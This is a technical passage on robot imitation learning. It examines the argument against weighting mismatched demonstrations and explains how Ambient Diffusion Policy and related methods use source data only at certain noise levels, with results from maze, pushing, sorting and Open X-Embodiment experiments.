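All the weights considered so far, whether set by hand or learned, multiply the entire loss of a source demonstration or of a window within it. If a demonstration shows a good route but jerky motion, the weight raises or lowers the influence of both together. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff et al., 2026) criticizes weighting for this reason and proposes a way to learn the route without the jerkiness.

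### The case against weighting

The criticism combines three premises:

1. A weight scales everything in a demonstration, useful and harmful alike.
2. Any positive weight on data from a different distribution biases the policy.
3. A weight of zero discards whatever was useful.

If all three hold, no weight can keep the benefit of a mismatched demonstration without some of the harm.

How much a single weight mixes useful and harmful content depends on how finely the method divides the data. BEACON weights windows of 16 actions, so it can keep a good grasp and drop the bad placement that follows, but it can't separate a good route from the jerky motion along it, because both are in the same 16 actions.

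The claim about bias holds if the policy treats source and target observations alike, because a perfectly fitted policy then reproduces the training mix, but it is weaker if the policy can distinguish the domains. In the earlier pushing study by Wei and colleagues, a simple classifier could distinguish simulation from reality with 100 percent accuracy using the policy's image features and 74 to 93 percent using its last layer. In a real-world rollout, most of the training examples closest to the policy's actions were real, although simulated demonstrations outnumbered real ones ten to one.

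Bias can also be worth accepting when target data are scarce, because a biased estimate can then have a lower total error than an unbiased one. In the same study, with ten real demonstrations, the best co-trained policy succeeded in 14 of 20 real rollouts, compared with two for target-only training. With 50 demonstrations, it succeeded in 19, compared with ten. With 150, target-only training succeeded every time, so adding source data could not raise the success rate.

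Discarding a demonstration loses useful information only if the target data don't already teach the same thing. The three premises therefore show that a method able to separate the useful content from the harmful could do better than any weighting, but not that weighting makes a policy worse than target-only training.

### How noise separates a plan from fine motion

Ambient Diffusion Policy makes this separation by using source data only at certain noise levels. It adapts a method for training image generators on poor images, which Daras et al. (2025), in *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, developed. A diffusion policy trains on noisy action sequences

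A_t = A_0 + σ_t × Z,

where A_0 is the recorded sequence, Z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ_t sets the noise level, which rises with t.

Suppose a source demonstration follows the same route as a target demonstration, but jitter shifts each of its 16 actions by 2 mm. Treated as points in 16 dimensions, the two sequences are 2 × √16 = 8 mm apart. A demonstration that passes the other side of an obstacle, and differs from the target by 100 mm at each action, is 400 mm from it. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each action in one of two sequences, an ideal classifier identifies the original sequence with probability Φ(distance/(2σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

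| Noise level σ | Smooth or jittery? (8 mm apart) | Left or right? (400 mm apart) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 84% | 100% |
| 40 mm | 54% | 100% |
| 400 mm | 50% | 69% |

At a noise level of 40 mm, the jitter has almost disappeared but the route is still obvious. Source data used only above that level can therefore help the policy choose a route, while only target data teach it to finish the motion smoothly. Perfect finishing steps could not enlarge the difference that remained at 40 mm, so the probability of any outcome would differ from its target value by at most 8 percentage points.

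The opposite case is a source that shares the grasp but differs in the task. Suppose the source robot picks up blocks correctly but puts them in the wrong bin, and the motions toward the two bins are also 400 mm apart. At 4 mm of noise, the noisy sequence still clearly heads for one bin, so the network only has to remove the noise. A wrong-bin demonstration can then safely teach it how to grip. At 400 mm of noise, the network has to choose the bin mainly from the camera image, and the same demonstration would teach it the wrong choice, so this source is useful only at low noise.

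#### The theory

Gaussian noise hides the fine detail of a motion first, because the noise is equally strong at every frequency, while the fast components that make up fine detail are weaker than the slow ones. In seven robot datasets, Wei and colleagues found that the energy of a motion component falls with its frequency f roughly as 1/f^α, with α between about 1.5 and 2.3. If α is 2, a component with ten times the frequency has a tenth of the amplitude.

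Daras et al. proved a general bound on how quickly noise brings two distributions p and q together:

TV(p_t, q_t) ≤ TV(p, q) × D/(2σ_t).

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. D is the largest distance between any two possible sequences. If routes are 400 mm apart, D is at least 400 mm. With noise below 200 mm, the bound can then exceed 1, which makes it useless.

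Wei and colleagues proved a sharper bound for domains that differ only in fast components. Suppose the domains agree at every frequency up to f*, and the energy at higher frequencies is at most C/f^α. Once σ_t² is at least C/(f*)^α,

TV(p_t, q_t) ≤ √2 × C / (σ_t² × √((2α − 1)(f*)^(2α−1))).

Doubling the noise now divides the bound by four instead of two, and the bound no longer depends on the overall size of the motion. The proof covers only zero-mean Gaussian sequences whose statistics are the same at every time step. Real demonstrations do not fit this description, since the gripper may close just once, at a particular moment.

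The theory for low noise is weaker. A second theorem limits how much the best estimate of one action changes when the network ignores all actions more than L steps away. The limit is αN/(8L) times the largest input, where N is the length of the sequence. With 16 actions, α = 2 and L = 4, the limit equals the largest input, so it rules out very little. Measurements on a trained policy are more convincing, because at low noise its estimate of the eighth action depended mostly on neighboring actions.

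The division between plan and fine motion can also blur. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) points out that robot actions have far fewer dimensions than images, so different strategies can lie close together and overlap at many noise levels. Two grasp points 10 mm apart give action sequences 40 mm apart. At 40 mm of noise, an ideal classifier would classify them correctly only 69 percent of the time, even if only one of the grasps works.

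### Setting the thresholds

The method gives each source dataset, or each example, two noise thresholds. The policy can train on source data at noise levels above t_min, where noise hides the differences in fine motion, and also at levels below t_max, where the choice of task no longer matters. Between the two thresholds, it trains on target data alone.

To set t_min, the researchers train a classifier to estimate the probability that a noisy action sequence came from the target data. They choose the lowest noise level at which the average estimate for source sequences exceeds 0.45. This threshold is looser than it looks, because even an ideal classifier can average 0.45 when the total variation distance between the noisy source and target distributions is 0.32. At that distance, it could identify a sequence's domain 66 percent of the time.

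The classifier also receives only actions, not observations. If the source and target robots both move blocks left and right equally often but sort the colors in opposite ways, their actions look the same. The classifier would then probably allow the source data at every noise level, including those at which the policy chooses a bin.

Setting t_max is harder. Daras et al. have an automatic method, but it set t_max to zero for nearly every dataset in Open X-Embodiment, which rules out using those datasets at low noise. Wei and colleagues instead searched over values or picked a small one by hand.

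After that, only the data sampler changes. It draws a noise level at random, then draws a training example from the data allowed at that level. The network, the loss and the way the policy runs stay the same.

This sampler also changes the mixing ratio. Suppose noise levels run from 0 to 100, t_max is 10, t_min is 60, and the two domains have equal weight wherever both are allowed. Source data are allowed at half the levels, so the target supplies 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 75 percent of the training examples instead of 50 percent.

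### Controlled tests

Wei and colleagues tuned the co-training ratio in four controlled tests. The source demonstrations had jerky paths in the maze and motion-planning tests, came from a simulator with different physics and appearance in the pushing test, and had blocks placed in the wrong bins in the sorting test. The table gives success rates, with the best version of Ambient Diffusion Policy in the last column.

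| Task | Target / source demonstrations | Trials | Target-only | Tuned co-training | Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 50 / 5,000 | 1,000 | 57.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Arm motion planning | 100,000 / 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 46.0% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 50 / 2,000 | 200 | 56.5% | 84.5% | 93.5% |
| Sorting blocks | 50 / 200 | 200 | 61.0% | 22.7% | 93.3% |

In the maze, co-training was already almost perfect, but its policy also learned the source demonstrations' jerkiness. Its average squared acceleration was 62.2, compared with 31.9 for target-only training and 31.0 for Ambient. In motion planning, Ambient only partly avoided the jerkiness. Its acceleration was 31.4, lower than co-training's 42.7 but about eight times the target-only value of 3.9.

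On the pushing task, the gain depended on setting t_min separately for each example. A single threshold for the whole source dataset gave 87.0 percent success, within the margin of error of co-training. Individual thresholds improved on co-training by about 3 to 15 percentage points (95 percent interval). Using source data at low noise as well did not help, as expected when the simulator models contact physics inaccurately.

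#### Sorting blocks into the wrong bins

Block sorting is the clearest case of negative transfer in these tests. Co-training did 38 points worse than target-only training, with an interval of about 29 to 47 points even if each trial of about four blocks counts as one observation. The policy became better at handling blocks but much worse at choosing bins.

| Training | Blocks placed in either bin | Placed blocks in the correct bin | Overall success |
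|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 61.9% | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| Source-only | 83.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Tuned co-training | 87.2% | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| Ambient, source at low noise only | 95.0% | 98.2% | 93.3% |

The harm was much larger than the argument about bias implies. The best co-training ratio gave the source only 10 percent of the weight, so a policy that reproduced the weighted mix would have put about one block in ten in the wrong bin. The actual policy misplaced 74 percent of the blocks it placed. The network may have memorized its training data, which can make weights lose their effect. The source made up 200 of the 250 demonstrations, or 80 percent, which is close to the 74 percent error rate.

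A further test supports the idea that policies learn different skills at different noise levels. The researchers trained a sorting policy on only source data at low noise and only target data at higher noise. It chose the correct bin 97.9 percent of the time and placed 93.8 percent of the blocks. In the maze, a policy trained on source data at high noise and target data at lower noise succeeded 99.0 percent of the time and moved smoothly. A better mixing ratio can't explain these results, because neither policy trained on both domains at the same noise level.

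### Results with Open X-Embodiment

The largest tests used Open X-Embodiment as the source for two tasks on a real robot. In one, the robot opened a drawer, put three unfamiliar objects in it and closed it. In the other, it stacked blocks into a tower. The researchers used either 27 datasets with about 1.28 million demonstrations or 48 datasets with about 1.40 million, and trained a separate classifier for each dataset to set its t_min. Each policy had 20 trials.

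With 50 target demonstrations of table cleaning, a policy trained only on those demonstrations completed 68.2 percent of the task, counting partial credit. Co-training added only 2 or 3 points, and using the larger source collection did not improve its result. The best Ambient policy scored 12 percent higher than co-training. With 150 target demonstrations, the target-only policy reached 80.1 percent, and Ambient's lead over co-training was at most 10 percent.

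The largest reported gain over co-training is a 33 percent increase in average tower height, not in success rate. Stacking four blocks instead of three, for example, would be a gain of that size. With 35 target demonstrations, Ambient's towers were up to 84 percent taller than those from target-only training.

Co-training did at least as well as target-only training on both tasks, so these tests show that Ambient makes better use of source data, but not that it prevents negative transfer. The researchers also fixed the co-training ratio at 0.5 without tuning it. Ambient gives target data a larger share, which may explain some of its lead.

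#### Training without dataset weights

Both methods normally used hand-set weights for the source datasets and gave the target dataset half of the total weight. On table cleaning, the researchers tried removing these weights, so that each dataset counted in proportion to its size. The weights improved the Ambient policies by 3 to 9 percent. Without the weights, the co-trained policies moved so dangerously that the researchers did not test them on the robot.

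The size of the source data makes the difference less surprising. With 50 target demonstrations and 1.4 million source demonstrations, unweighted co-training draws a target demonstration about once every 28,000 examples. Ambient still trains on target data alone at intermediate noise levels, regardless of the weights. Its thresholds therefore partly substitute for the weights used in co-training, although adding weights still helps.

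### Human demonstrations and precise insertion

*X-Diffusion* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to human demonstrations. A person may pick up a plate by sliding their fingers underneath, which a two-fingered gripper can't do, but the motion still shows where the plate should go. X-Diffusion converts hand motions into gripper motions and finds the lowest noise level at which a classifier gives each one at least a 50 percent chance of being a robot's. It trains on the motion only above that level. Unlike Ambient's classifier, this one also takes the robot's state and the scene as input, so it can detect a familiar motion in the wrong situation.

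The researchers collected five robot and 100 human demonstrations for each of five tasks. They report an average success rate 16 percent higher than plain co-training and manual filtering achieved. They tested each method with ten rollouts per task, or 50 in total, which is too few to be confident of a difference that size.

Manual filtering tests whether giving a demonstration zero weight wastes useful data. The researchers replayed the human motions on the robot and discarded the roughly half that failed. Training on the rest worked better than using everything, but X-Diffusion, which kept all the demonstrations, did better still on every task. The robot seems to have learned something even from motions it could not perform.

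In *Imperfection for Precision*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of harm on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 precise demonstrations of plugging in a cable with about 0.3 mm of clearance. Adding 50 less precise demonstrations from a handheld gripper cut success from 78.3 to 25.0 percent over 60 trials per policy. This loss, with an interval of about 38 to 68 percentage points, is clear negative transfer between ways of recording the same task.

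Their method uses the handheld data only at high noise, and precise demonstrations of a different insertion task only at low noise. To set the low-noise threshold, they swap either the noisy action or the task context, such as the images and instruction, with that of another example and measure how much the prediction changes. They use the other task's data only at noise levels where swapping the action changes the prediction at least as much as swapping the context. In their cable data, the two swaps had equal effects at a noise level of about 0.43, on a scale where 1 is pure noise. This measurement is an alternative to choosing t_max by hand. They report gains of up to 31.7 points from adding imperfect data, and better results than common ways of reweighting the sources.

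### Labeling the domain or the quality of the data

A simpler option is to label each training example by its source. On the sorting task, adding a label for the sorting direction raised co-training from 22.7 to 90.3 percent success, because the label specified which of two conflicting tasks the policy should perform. Ambient reached 93.3 percent without the label and 92.8 percent with it, so the label alone provided nearly all of the benefit.

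Labels can also help when the domains differ in physics. In the earlier pushing study, making the simulated images match the target's lowered the success rate because the images no longer indicated which physics applied. Adding a domain label restored the success rate. Exaggerating the label's effect at run time did not improve on ordinary co-training, so the label seems to help by removing ambiguity, not by making the two behaviors more different.

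Quality labels work in a similar way. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a large robot model from 2026, uses them to train on demonstrations of mixed quality. But someone has to judge the quality of each demonstration, and a poor demonstration may be the only one that covers a particular state. The policy then has no example of good behavior in that state and has to extrapolate.

Another approach splits the policy into two models. In *Latent Diffusion Planning for Imitation Learning*, Xie, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) train a planner that can use demonstrations without recorded actions, and a separate model that chooses the actions and can learn from imperfect data.

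The main alternatives each need something that weighting does not, but all can be combined with it.

| Approach | What it needs | Use with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient Diffusion Policy | A diffusion or similar policy, a trusted dataset, a shared action format and noise thresholds | Tested with hand-set dataset weights, which added 3 to 9 percent |
| X-Diffusion | The same, plus hand tracking and a shared representation of the scene | Possible, by weighting the human data wherever the method allows them |
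| Domain label | An extra input to the policy, and the target's label at run time | Tested with different mixing ratios |
| Quality label | A judgment of each demonstration's quality | Possible, since the label does not fix how often the policy sees each example |

Ambient Diffusion Policy also doesn't correct for differences in what the robot observes. The researchers tried adding noise to the observations and using guidance, but neither improved table cleaning. Adaptive weights could help by favoring source examples whose observations resemble the target's, while the noise thresholds handle differences in the actions. A learner could also set a separate weight for each source dataset at each noise level. Ambient's thresholds would then be a special case in which some of the weights are zero. Wei and colleagues compared Ambient with hand-set and tuned mixing ratios but not with learned weights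 such as BEACON's, so it is not yet clear how much combining the two approaches would help.
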